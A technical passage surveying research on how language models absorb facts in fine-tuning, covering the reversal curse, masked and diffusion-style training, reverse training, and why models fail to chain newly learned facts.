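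The training seems to have made the models more willing to accept unfamiliar names without confusing them much about familiar ones. No model in the comparison was trained only on true documents, so the cause could be the documents' confident style rather than their falsehood. Sutradhar and Roger also decoded the models' internal activations into words and counted terms such as "false" and "mistaken". These terms rarely appeared when a model read its own implanted fact but did appear when it read facts implanted in other models, so its ability to recognise falsehoods had weakened but not disappeared.

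### Traces in unrelated text

Narrow fine-tuning can leave traces in a model's activations even on text unrelated to the training subject. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the original and fine-tuned versions of a model on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. For each of the first five token positions, they subtracted the original model's average activations in a middle layer from the fine-tuned model's, then converted the difference into the tokens it most strongly suggested. Depending on the model, 20 to 80 percent of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data. Adding an amplified version of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text resembling its training documents. With this change, a model trained on false baking advice responded to a request for a joke with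 something like a cake recipe.

They gave these clues to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. Twenty of the models had learned false facts from documents, and the rest had undergone other kinds of narrow training. With the clues and up to five test prompts per model, GPT-5 identified the general subject in 91 percent of cases. Without the clues, it did so in 39 percent of cases, even with 50 prompts.

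Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. Every training document is about the same subject, so a model can lower its loss by making that subject more probable in every context. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the difference with the original model's values. Predictions of the training documents got worse in all three models. Predictions of ordinary text improved in Qwen and Llama, as one would expect if the models had overfitted. They did not improve in Gemma, whose activations had changed so much that almost any such replacement disrupted the model.

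Unrelated text reduced the traces, as it had reduced unwanted mentions. Adding 4,000 web texts to 40,000 synthetic documents clearly weakened the traces, and with 80,000 web texts the fine-tuned models' activations no longer noticeably steered the models towards the training documents. In a one-billion-parameter Llama, the smallest addition removed most of the trace but also reduced how well the model learned the false fact. Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B lost much less of what they had learned.

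## Facts asked in reverse: next-token training against masked reconstruction

A model trained on a false baking temperature can carry it over into recipes, code and safety advice, but a model can also learn a fact in only one direction. If the training text always gives a person's name before the description, the model may be unable to supply the name when given the description. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse* and showed how complete it can be.

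### Invented celebrities

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent people and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". Every training sentence put the name first for 30 of these people and the description first for another 30. Each of these facts appeared in 30 wordings. A further group of facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements can be reversed. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 model answered correctly after fine-tuning.

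| Order in the training text | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50 percent is partly an effect of the scoring, because a long description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.

A model can score zero even if training made the right name more probable, because the name may still not be the top answer. Berglund and colleagues tested for this by giving the model a description and comparing the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the same dataset. They found no difference. They also tried other model sizes, another family of models, a question-and-answer format and a dataset more than ten times as large, but none of these helped.

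Models can reverse a statement when it is in the prompt. GPT-4, for example, can infer "B is A" when given "A is B", so the failure to reverse facts learned in training comes from what training stores, not from an inability to make the inference.

The effect is milder for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time. When Berglund and colleagues took the resulting 1,573 pairs and asked for the parent's child, it succeeded only 33 percent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is weaker because they could not see GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid questions about private individuals. However, Llama models without that kind of training had the same gap.

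### What next-token training leaves out

Write A for the name "Ilse Varnholt" and B for "Trieste". The probability that both appear in a sentence can be split in two ways:

p(A, B) = p(A) p(B | A) = p(B) p(A | B)

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, explain the reversal curse through such splits, or factorizations. A text of D tokens has D! of them, one for each order in which a model could predict the tokens. Next-token training uses only the left-to-right order. On "Ilse Varnholt keeps the lighthouse at Trieste", it trains p(A), the probability of opening with her name, and p(B | A), the probability of Trieste once the name has appeared. The question "Who keeps the lighthouse at Trieste?" needs p(A | B). In principle, this follows from the other two by Bayes' rule:

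p(A | B) = p(A) p(B | A) / Σ p(A′) p(B | A′)

where the sum runs over every possible keeper A′. But a language model does not carry out this calculation when it reads a question. It predicts the next token from a context that contains B, and training on the sentence never adjusted its weights to produce A in such a context.

*Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs* (Pan, Hahami and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in terms of weight changes. When the model fails to predict "Trieste", training changes how it represents the earlier words, so that its representation of "Ilse Varnholt" helps predict "Trieste". When it fails to predict "Ilse", "Trieste" has not yet appeared, so training on that error cannot make the representation of "Trieste" help predict her name.

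This explains why rewording helps only with forward questions unless it also changes the order. It also suggests making the model predict each part of a text from every other part. Kitouni and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on a simple task in which models memorised pairs of token sequences, a key and a value. After next-token training, a model could always supply the value from the key but never the key from the value. Adding a copy of each text with its tokens in reverse order did not help, because a model trained this way learns to produce names backwards, as in "Varnholt Ilse".

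Training the model to restore hidden tokens worked only when the share of hidden tokens varied. With a fixed share, as in BERT, an older model usually trained with 15 percent of tokens hidden, accuracy was about 21 percent in both directions. When the share was drawn at random between 0 and 100 percent for each example, accuracy was 100 percent in both directions.

A short calculation shows why the share matters. To learn the keeper from the place, the model needs examples that hide the whole name but leave "Trieste" visible. If "Ilse" is visible, the model can guess "Varnholt" from it without using the place. For a name of k tokens and a one-token place, a share t produces such an example with probability

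tᵏ (1 − t)

which averages 1 / ((k + 1)(k + 2)) when t is uniform between 0 and 1.

| Length of the name | Useful examples at a fixed 15% | Useful examples at a varying share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 1 in 52 | 1 in 12 |
| 5 tokens | about 1 in 15,500 | 1 in 42 |

Even when the share of masked tokens varies, only a minority of training examples help with reverse recall, which may be why it develops slowly. On 10,000 invented biographies, a model trained with varying masks could name 68 percent of people from their birth dates, compared with none after next-token training. Its reverse accuracy was still improving long after its forward accuracy reached 100 percent.

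The advantage was much smaller on real text. Kitouni and colleagues trained models with 100 million parameters on Wikipedia passages and asked about facts in them. Varying the masks raised backward accuracy from 4.3 to 7.9 percent, but forward accuracy was 11 percent, compared with 14 percent for next-token training.

### Masked diffusion models

A masked diffusion model uses this varying objective from the start of its training. To write an answer, it begins with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, looking at the words on both sides of each blank. Its training loss is

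L = −E [ (1/t) Σᵢ hᵢ log p(xᵢ | x̃) ]

Here x is the original text and x̃ is a copy in which each token is hidden with probability t, where t is drawn afresh for each example. The indicator hᵢ is 1 if token i is hidden and 0 otherwise, so only hidden tokens contribute to the loss. E is the average over texts, values of t and random choices of which tokens to hide. The factor 1/t corrects for the larger number of terms in the sum when more tokens are hidden. With this factor, the loss is an upper bound on the negative log-probability of the whole text.

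Suppose t is 0.5 and the copy reads "____ ____ keeps the ____ at Trieste". The loss is then

2 × [−log p(Ilse | x̃) − log p(Varnholt | x̃) − log p(lighthouse | x̃)]

The first two terms train the model to predict the keeper from the place. Another copy might hide "Trieste" and leave the name visible, which trains the forward direction.

Pan and colleagues compared LLaDA, a diffusion model with eight billion parameters, with ordinary Llama and Qwen models. They used the 60 statements about invented celebrities, 100 invented biographies like the ones Allen-Zhu and Li used, and 94 Wikipedia articles about events in 2025. Forward questions followed the order of the text, and backward questions reversed it. In a backward question about a biography, the model was given three details, such as a birthplace, a major and an employer, and had to name the person. They scored each response by the share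 of the correct answer's words it contained.

After training on the plain biographies, LLaDA scored 0.89 on forward questions and 0.70 on backward ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.12 and 0.00. Llama's accuracy peaked early and then fell as the model overfitted, while LLaDA's did not.

Diffusion models can also show the reversal curse. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained LLaDA on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B", then on questions that asked for the parent. It answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92 percent of the time, but "Who is B's child?" only 47 percent and "Whose parent is B?" 25 percent.

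Much of the difficulty in this experiment may have come from unfamiliar question forms. In the second stage, the question always stayed visible and the model only had to restore the answer, so it practised just one direction. The model also scored only 24 percent on "Whose child is A?", a rewording of the question about A's parent.

He and colleagues attribute part of the failure to broken names, which accounted for 27 percent of the errors they analysed. To address this, they mask a whole name whenever the random mask touches any part of it. For a two-token name, this would raise the share of useful examples from 1 in 12 to 1 in 4. Whole-name masking, combined with 200 reversed facts and 200 exercises on inverse relations, raised accuracy on "Who is B's child?" only from 46.7 to 49.8 percent.

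### Masked fine-tuning for ordinary models

Most language models in use predict text from left to right, and retraining them as diffusion models would be expensive. Pan and colleagues found that an ordinary model can gain much of the same benefit if the exercise is in the prompt. Their method, masked fine-tuning, works in four steps:

1. Draw a share between 5 and 95 percent and hide that share of the document's tokens at random.
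2. Put the damaged copy in the prompt, with an instruction to recover the original.
3. Train the model to write out the full document, scoring every token of it with the usual next-token loss.
4. Repeat with a new mask each time the document comes round.

Masked reconstruction uses the same loss as question-answer fine-tuning, with the masked document as the question and the original as the answer. Suppose the original is "Ilse Varnholt keeps the lighthouse at Trieste" and the prompt contains "____ ____ keeps the ____ at Trieste". The model still predicts from left to right, but "Trieste" now comes before "Ilse", so the error on "Ilse" can change how the model uses "Trieste". The model then predicts "Varnholt" from "Ilse" and the prompt, copies "keeps the", recalls "lighthouse" and copies "at Trieste". If the prompt instead contains "Ilse Varnholt keeps ____ ____ ____ ____", the model must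 recall "Trieste" from the name.

The table compares training methods for Llama 3.1 8B, with LLaDA for reference.

| Training | Biographies, forward | Biographies, backward | Wikipedia, forward | Wikipedia, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Plain text | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Paraphrases in the same order | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Masked fine-tuning | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
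| Masked fine-tuning with paraphrases | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| LLaDA, plain text | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

Paraphrases that reordered the information in the Wikipedia articles raised Llama's backward score to 0.63, as expected from the factorization argument. Masked fine-tuning also raised backward scores on biographies from near zero to between 0.62 and 0.75 in three other Llama and Qwen models.

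When Pan and colleagues replaced the damaged document in the prompt with random tokens, accuracy fell to the level of plain training and the reversal curse returned. This suggests that the extra text did not help simply by making each example different. The share of hidden tokens did not need to vary during fine-tuning, since fixed shares of 50 or 75 percent could work as well. Hiding no tokens failed completely because the model could then copy the document from the prompt, as in the translation exercise.

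The scoring method probably inflates the Wikipedia results. The articles were 110 to 125 tokens long, and the models could write up to 128 tokens, so a model that recited the whole article would get nearly full marks for any question about it. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, the best masked model was asked when a hockey tournament took place and recited the entire article, including the final score and the bronze medal match. Much earlier in training, it had given only the dates.

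Finding the right article from a detail in the middle is still an achievement, since the models trained on plain text could not do it, but it is less than answering the question. Scoring by word overlap may also explain why paraphrases lowered the masked model's Wikipedia scores, since a model that recites a reworded article will miss some of the exact words in the reference answers. Pan and colleagues also chose each model's best checkpoint by its score on the test questions, which somewhat inflates all the results.

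A related method for mathematics hides parts of a worked solution and scores the model only on the hidden tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Llama 3.2 3B scored 68.6 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 73.5 percent after the masked version. The gains were only 0.3 to 1.3 points for Qwen3 4B on GSM8K and for both models on the harder MATH problems, so the method's value for mathematics is less clear.

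Masked fine-tuning roughly doubles the computation per step because each example contains the document twice. Pan and colleagues argue that faster convergence makes up for this, but the convergence rates they fitted to the Wikipedia results are lower for masked fine-tuning than for any of the alternatives. The clearer saving is that masked fine-tuning doesn't require generating paraphrases.

### One fact or two?

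In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found few signs that models that can answer in both directions have learned the fact as a whole. They taught models facts from several invented datasets, showing many of the facts in both directions so that the models could learn that the relations were reversible. They then tested the reverse of facts that the models had seen in only one direction, and models trained on next-token prediction still scored near zero.

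The table gives accuracy on reverse questions for masked fine-tuning and for a BERT-style model that uses context from both directions. The last column shows results when the subject of the fact, such as the celebrity's name, was never masked.

| Dataset | Masked fine-tuning | BERT-style masking | Subject never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 99.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 16.7% | 60.2% | 0% |
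| Invented celebrities | 45.0% | 86.4% | 0% |

The zeros show that looking in both directions is not enough for a model to learn to name the subject. Training must also sometimes require it to restore the subject. The scores for masked fine-tuning are far lower than Pan and colleagues' on similar celebrity data, where Llama scored 0.95 when asked for a name from its description. The two teams used different models and scoring, so the gap could have several causes, but the method evidently does not eliminate the reversal curse in every setting.

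Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal activations just before answering the forward and reverse versions of a fact. If a model stored both versions as a single fact, their activations should be more alike than those for unrelated facts, or at least differ in a consistent way. The activations were far apart, and after masked fine-tuning, a linear classifier could not distinguish the difference between a fact and its reverse from the difference between two unrelated facts. A nonlinear link remains possible, but the simplest reading is that the model had learned two separate associations, one for each direction.

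Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, seem at first to reach the opposite conclusion, since they explain reversal through shared storage. Restoring the hidden name in "____ keeps the lighthouse at Trieste" trains the model to find Ilse when the blank comes before Trieste, but in an answer to a reverse question, the blank comes after it. They start from a gap in the usual account, which is that masking alone does not explain why what the model learns with the blank before Trieste should carry over when the blank comes after.

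In a diffusion model with one layer, they show, the score for answer A at a blank is a sum over the visible tokens:

z_A = Σₖ αₖ Y(A, xₖ)

The weight αₖ is the attention that the blank gives to token xₖ, and depends on where the two stand. Y(A, xₖ) is how strongly that token supports A, and does not depend on position. If B appears once, the gradient of the loss on a text with A hidden is

∂L / ∂Y(A, B) = −α (1 − p_A)

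which is the familiar predicted probability minus the target, multiplied by the attention. A training step of size η thus raises Y(A, B) by ηα(1 − p_A). When B later appears on the other side of the blank, with attention α′, the score for A rises by ηαα′(1 − p_A), provided the attention weights stay the same. If the two attention weights are 0.5 and 0.4 and p_A is close to zero, the reverse arrangement gains 0.2η without any direct training.

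In Jeon and colleagues' experiment with a one-layer masked model and ten-token sequences, training only on the forward direction brought reverse accuracy to 43 percent, compared with zero for a next-token model. Reverse accuracy depended on how the model represented position. It fell to 11.5 percent with a method that mixes position into the stored support, and rose to 99.8 percent with one that only subtracts a distance penalty from the attention scores. In LLaDA, training on forward statements steadily raised the probability of the correct answer in the reverse direction, though it stayed below the forward probability.

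These findings are consistent if we distinguish the order of the names in a sentence from which name a question gives. In Jeon and colleagues' model, the two word orders share Y(A, B), the support that Trieste gives to Ilse. The forward question, which gives Ilse and asks for Trieste, uses a different entry, Y(B, A). Masked training teaches both entries because it hides each name in turn. If it never hides A, it doesn't teach Y(A, B), which would explain the zeros in Coda-Forno and colleagues' last column. Next-token training on "A is B" teaches only Y(B, A).

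A correct answer to a reverse question is poor evidence that a model understands a fact the way a person does. Someone who learns who keeps a lighthouse can usually also say which lighthouse that person keeps, without having practised the reverse. A masked model seems to need training in both directions, even though it could work out the reverse if the statement were in its context. Correcting a false fact in one direction may well leave the other unchanged, so anyone editing a model should test both.

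### Other ways to teach the reverse

A trainer can also keep the same objective and reverse the text. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, train on each text twice, once as written and once with the words in reverse order but names kept intact. The example sentence becomes "Trieste at lighthouse the keeps Ilse Varnholt". A second version cuts the text into random segments of up to 25 tokens and reverses their order, with a marker between segments.

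The table shows the results of fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on the invented celebrities.

| Fine-tuning | Name from description, text gave name first | Description from name, text gave description first |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Reversed, names kept intact | 89.7% | 6.0% |
| Reversed in random segments | 99.0% | 70.0% |

Keeping only names intact helped little with the second kind of question because the model had to produce a long description whose words it had seen only in reverse order. Forward accuracy hardly changed. Pan and colleagues got much worse results from reverse training, with a backward score of 0.01 on biographies, but they kept only names intact and did not try random segments.

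Reversed text can also teach something false, since "Alice likes Bob" does not mean that Bob likes Alice. Kitouni and colleagues tested this with chains of three items, where a model that confuses the two directions names the wrong neighbour. Training on unmarked reversed text led to this error 44 percent of the time. The error did not occur when a marker showed which text was reversed, or when training used varying masks.

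Another approach changes the model's attention instead of the text. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces BICO, which lets a left-to-right model attend to later tokens during fine-tuning. BICO masks 15 percent of the tokens and trains the model to predict only those. Llama was pretrained without attending to later tokens, so BICO treats a token three places ahead, for example, as if it were three places behind. After fine-tuning, the model goes back to reading from left to right.

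BICO raised Llama 7B's accuracy on reverse questions about celebrities from 0 to 68 percent, with no loss on forward questions. It did not significantly improve accuracy when the description came first in training and the question asked for that description. On reversed mathematics problems, in which the model gets the answer and must find a missing number, accuracy rose only from 5.3 to 6.5 percent.

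Models trained only to restore hidden tokens also had trouble stopping when they wrote, and tended to produce long descriptions that were on topic but inaccurate. Lv and colleagues therefore use ordinary next-token training in half of the steps by default. When next-token training made up about a quarter of the steps, reverse accuracy reached roughly 80 percent and the model could still write normally.

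*KItCAT* (Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues, 2026) makes a smaller change to next-token training by replacing some of the input tokens with random ones while keeping the original targets. For example, the model must still predict "Trieste" after "Ilse Varnholt seven the lighthouse at". The replacements change on each pass, so the model rarely sees the same input twice and cannot rely on one exact sequence of words. Allen-Zhu and Li got a similar benefit from shuffling their biographies.

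In tests on two technical manuals, 24 invented companies and obscure Wikipedia subjects, random replacement raised Mistral 7B's average accuracy from 17.6 to 27.7 percent. It helped two other models much less, raising Qwen3 14B from 17.8 to 18.5 percent and Llama 2 7B from 13.9 to 14.4 percent. Using a mask token instead of a random one worked slightly better in both of these models. For the invented companies, masking matched the accuracy of training on ten times as many texts, most of them paraphrases, with about 15 percent of the computation. Combining masking with another kind of generated text, which discusses how pairs and triples of subjects in a document relate to each other, worked best and raised accuracy from 36.1 to 53.1 percent.

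Pulivarthi and colleagues did not test KItCAT on reverse questions, and it would probably not help with them. The damaged input still contains only the words before the target, so the model is never trained to predict "Ilse" from "Trieste". Masked fine-tuning also hides tokens, but its input includes the words after the target.

### Side effects

There is little evidence on whether training on reversed text damages older knowledge. Golovneva and colleagues ran nine general benchmarks, but on models that had used reversed text throughout pretraining. A model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained with random-segment reversal, averaged 48.8 percent. A standard model averaged 47.5 percent when trained on the same text without reversed copies, and 49.4 percent when trained on twice as much text, which took the same computation as reverse training. Reversed text therefore seems harmless as part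 of a large, varied collection. A small set of new facts, repeated many times in an unnatural order, might have a different effect.

Neither Pan and colleagues nor Pulivarthi and colleagues measured forgetting. The mathematics results do not fill this gap, because they come from models trained on mathematics, not on new facts. The missing measurement matters most for masked fine-tuning, which changed all the weights and often trained for a very long time. In the hockey example, the best checkpoint came after 5,120 steps of 64 examples each, or roughly 3,500 passes through the 94 articles. Kaplan and colleagues found that damage to held-out known facts was proportional to how much a model learned, so a method that teaches each fact in two directions may well do more damage than one that teaches it in one.

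## Facts that must be combined: recall without use

Language models often fail at questions that combine two facts, such as the one about the country where Ilse Varnholt works, unless they can write out the intermediate step. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large open models such as DeepSeek and Kimi could combine real facts with reasoning turned off, for example to give the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. The models could answer both parts separately, but they answered only 37 to 64 percent of the combined questions correctly. When the prompt stated the facts, with invented names so that the models could not rely on memory, they answered every two-fact question correctly.

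Combining facts can be even harder when a model learned them in fine-tuning. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, studied models that had memorised new facts almost perfectly but could rarely combine them.

### A gene, a drug and an embryo

Dai and colleagues took their facts from two knowledge graphs in the STaRK collection, one biomedical and one academic. A knowledge graph stores each fact as a pair of things joined by a relation, and they turned each fact into a question with a short answer. Before training, six Qwen and Llama models with one to eight billion parameters answered only 3.8 to 6.0 percent of these questions correctly, so the facts were probably new to them. However, some questions have several right answers, such as which gene is active in an embryo, so a model could know a good deal about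 the subject and still not give the listed answer.

The models trained on single facts, and the test questions required them to combine these facts in one of two ways.

| Type | Facts in the training data | Test question |
|---|---|---|
| Chaining | IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo; the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3 | Which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in the embryo? |
| Intersection | ALB is a carrier for the drug acitretin; ALB is a carrier for propiolactone; acitretin can cause tinnitus | Which gene or protein is a carrier for both drugs? |

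The chaining question leaves out IGFBP3, which links the two facts, so the model has to get from "embryo" to IGFBP3 and from there to mecasermin. The intersection question is much easier because its answer is also the answer to two of the training questions. A model can ignore propiolactone, name a carrier for acitretin, and be right, as long as it avoids the distractor, tinnitus. A high score on intersection questions is therefore weak evidence that the model has combined the two facts.

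The table shows the range of scores across the six models after 50 passes through 1,000 facts with LoRA.

| Test | Biomedical facts | Academic facts |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of the trained facts | 98.6–99.8% | 97.4–99.1% |
| Chaining | 7.8–18.2% | 4.6–8.2% |
| Intersection | 77.4–87.4% | 92.8–98.2% |

Accuracy at chaining facts stayed between 8 and 18 percent as the number of biomedical facts the models learned rose from 100 to 10,000. Training on documents does not seem to avoid the problem either. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) reports that this training barely improved answers to multi-step questions about events in 2024.

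### The gap and the lag

Dai and colleagues describe the failure with two quantities. The accuracy gap is the difference between recall and use at the end of training:

ΔA = A_recall − A_use

The time lag is the number of extra passes through the data that a model needs before it can use what it recalls:

ΔT = T_use − T_recall

T_recall is the first pass after which the model can state the new facts. T_use is the first of ten consecutive passes in which it always answers the combined question correctly.

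The lag between recalling facts and using them was measured by fine-tuning a separate copy of a model on the facts behind each question. With LoRA, Qwen2.5-1.5B recalled the facts for a chaining question after an average of 10.9 passes. In the runs where it learned to answer the question reliably, it began to do so after an average of 16.9 passes, a lag of six passes. After 30 passes it answered 33 percent of the chaining questions correctly, 67 points below its recall accuracy. With full fine-tuning, the model recalled the facts after 2.1 passes and used them after 4.4, and its final chaining accuracy rose to 59 percent. In two Llama models, however, chaining accuracy was about 30 percent with either method.

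The lag partly reflects how it is defined. Recall requires only one success, but use requires ten in a row, so a model whose answers fluctuate will show a lag even if it gave the right answer early. The average for use also excludes runs that never succeeded.

The 33 percent may also exaggerate how often the model combined the facts. Each copy had trained on only two answers, such as IGFBP3 and mecasermin, so a model that just repeated one of them would often be right. The results with 1,000 facts are a better guide.

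### Moving a fact to another layer

A model processes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has an internal state, a long list of numbers that the next layers use. Dai and colleagues suspected that the new facts were present in some of these states, but not in the layers that combine facts. They tested this with self-patching, which works as follows on the embryo question:

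1. Run the fine-tuned model on the question and save the state of "embryo" after one layer.
2. Run the same question again and, at a different layer, replace the state of "embryo" with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the model now answers "mecasermin".
4. Repeat this for every pair of layers.

The patched state comes from the same model reading the same question, so the procedure adds no outside information. It still raised chaining accuracy by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. On the biomedical facts, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 11.4 to 54.2 percent. The most effective patches moved a state from an early or late layer into a middle one.

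Dai and colleagues also patched models throughout training. Among the Llama 3.1 8B runs that eventually succeeded, some patch produced the right answer in 73 percent as soon as the model had memorised the facts, whereas the unpatched model was right in only 12 percent at that point. Patching then worked for more and more pairs of layers, until the model no longer needed a patch. In failed runs, this spread stopped before the model could answer unaided. Their explanation is that training has little further effect once the model can recite the facts, whether or not the middle layers can use them.

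These results support the idea that the model often has the information it needs but fails to use it. They are much less clear about how often this happens, because a question counted as recovered if any pair of layers gave the right answer. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers, so each question got 1,296 tries, and some could have succeeded by luck. Users couldn't reach the reported 54.2 percent in practice, because nobody could pick the right pair without knowing the answer, so the figure is an upper bound.

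As a control, they inserted states from unrelated questions, which raised the same model's accuracy to only 18.4 percent. But they inserted each unrelated state only at the layer it came from, so the control had 36 tries instead of 1,296. A comparison of token positions is more convincing. In about 500 failed runs with Qwen2.5-7B, patching the named entity recovered 64 percent of the answers, while patching a random token recovered 14 percent, a difference that chance alone is unlikely to explain.

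Patching a state from a late layer into a middle one also sends it through some layers twice, so part of the gain may come from extra computation. Extra computation would not explain why patches from early layers work, since these skip layers.

### Training the layers to agree

Layer-wise representation self-distillation (LRSD) builds the move from a late layer to a middle one into training. It adds a penalty to the usual loss on the answer:

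L = L_task + λ × (1/n) Σᵢ ‖mᵢ − sᵢ‖² / ‖sᵢ‖²

The sum runs over the n tokens of the entity's name. mᵢ is the state of token i halfway through the model's layers, and sᵢ is its state three quarters of the way through. Training treats sᵢ as fixed, so the penalty pulls mᵢ towards sᵢ and not the reverse. The model still trains only on single facts and needs no patching afterwards. Unlike the loss on the answer, the penalty does not disappear once the model can recite a fact.

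| Model | Chaining, ordinary fine-tuning | Chaining, LRSD | Recall, ordinary fine-tuning | Recall, LRSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.5% | 16.6% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | 18.7% | 99.5% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.9% | 10.6% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.2% | 15.7% | 99.4% | 98.2% |

With λ = 1, LRSD improved chaining in all twelve comparisons (four models with three random seeds each), but even the best model failed more than four fifths of the chaining questions. Applying the same penalty to the tokens just before the entity had no effect, so the position of the penalty matters.

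The direction of the pull seems to matter less. In pilot runs with Qwen2.5-3B, pulling layer 18 towards the later layer 27 raised chaining from about 10 to 18.7 percent, and pulling it towards the earlier layer 11 raised chaining to 15.9 percent. Making the states of different layers more alike may therefore help in itself, even when it doesn't bring late information down to the middle.

### The wrong layer or the wrong form?

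Storing facts in the wrong layers does not seem to be the whole problem, because a model failed to combine facts even when trained to store them in the right order. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) used facts about invented couples and birthplaces. They trained only the lower layers of Llama 3 8B on who was married to whom, and only layers above those on where the spouses were born. Without written reasoning, the model still did no better than chance when asked for the birthplace of someone's spouse. GPT-4o also scored at chance after ordinary fine-tuning on such facts.

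The models did better when they wrote out their reasoning, or when both facts appeared in the same training document. They also had some success when one fact came from pretraining. Llama 3 8B answered about 20 percent of questions that combined an invented fact with a real one, such as who created an invented person's favourite programming language. Balesni and colleagues suggest that learning to say a name may not produce the internal state the model needs to look up another fact about the thing named.

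*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in a small model trained from scratch on symbols. When the model answered a question about a single fact, its lower layers found the answer and its upper layers only turned it into output. The upper layers therefore never learned to look up the fact themselves, which they would need to do when it came second in a chain. The model could chain two facts reliably only if its training had already included using the second fact in that position. Making the upper and lower halves share weights removed the limitation. This fits the pilot results for LRSD, in which bringing layers closer together helped in both directions.

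*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested the form of the stored fact more directly, by altering one real fact at a time and asking questions that combined it with an old one. After Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned on the altered fact that the skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia, it gave the official language of her country as "Latvia". The paper's method, LEGIBLE, trains the model so that the phrase "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya" produces the internal state that "Latvia" produced in the original model when it read "This is about Latvia". It also keeps the states for three other people's countries unchanged. The table compares the methods on Qwen2.5-7B. The last two columns give the share of previously correct answers that stayed correct.

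| Training | Combined questions | Facts with the same relation | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 42% | 83% |
| LRSD | 23% | 16% | 55% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 66% | 92% |

The original model answered 54 percent of the corresponding questions about its own facts. On Llama 3 8B, LRSD preserved 7 percent of the unrelated facts, compared with 65 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. Dai and colleagues had checked only that their models still recalled the new facts, a test that would not reveal this damage.

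The two experiments differ too much to show that LRSD never helps. Dai and colleagues taught 1,000 facts together and tested pairs of new facts, while Shi repeated each altered fact for 40 passes and combined it with something the model already knew. LEGIBLE also depends on existing knowledge, since its target is the model's own state for a familiar name. A model has no comparably useful state for an obscure gene it hasn't learned about.

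### The same facts in the prompt or in the weights

Models combine facts much more easily when the facts are in the prompt than when they were learned through fine-tuning, but the advantage varies with the task. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset of invented information or put the dataset in the prompt, using an eighth of the documents for the largest datasets. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to several possible answers.

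The difference was greatest for the invented celebrities that Berglund and colleagues used to show the reversal curse. With the dataset in its prompt, the model almost always picked the right name for a description from four options. After fine-tuning, it almost never did, although random guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. It always preferred the wrong names that had followed a description in training. The near-zero score therefore reflects a learned preference for those names, not only a failure to connect the description to the right name.

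The prompt's advantage over fine-tuning was smaller for reversed comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Its advantage was large for syllogisms, which require drawing a conclusion from two statements like "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". Fine-tuned models still did better than chance on syllogisms, perhaps because some conclusions resemble the word patterns in the training text.

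Fine-tuning also did better than chance on reversals in a larger dataset, which disguised real facts about 110 categories of animals and objects with nonsense words. Other facts in such a dataset can support the answer. For example, a model trained on "birds include eagles" may be more likely to judge that eagles are birds if it has also been trained on the fact that eagles have wings. Putting the facts in the prompt worked moderately better than fine-tuning overall, but hardly better for categories about which the model was given only one fact.

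A model must also be able to use a long prompt well. On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller version of Gemini did worse with the dataset in its prompt than after fine-tuning on it. Giving the celebrities nonsense names also made the larger model considerably worse at using the prompt.

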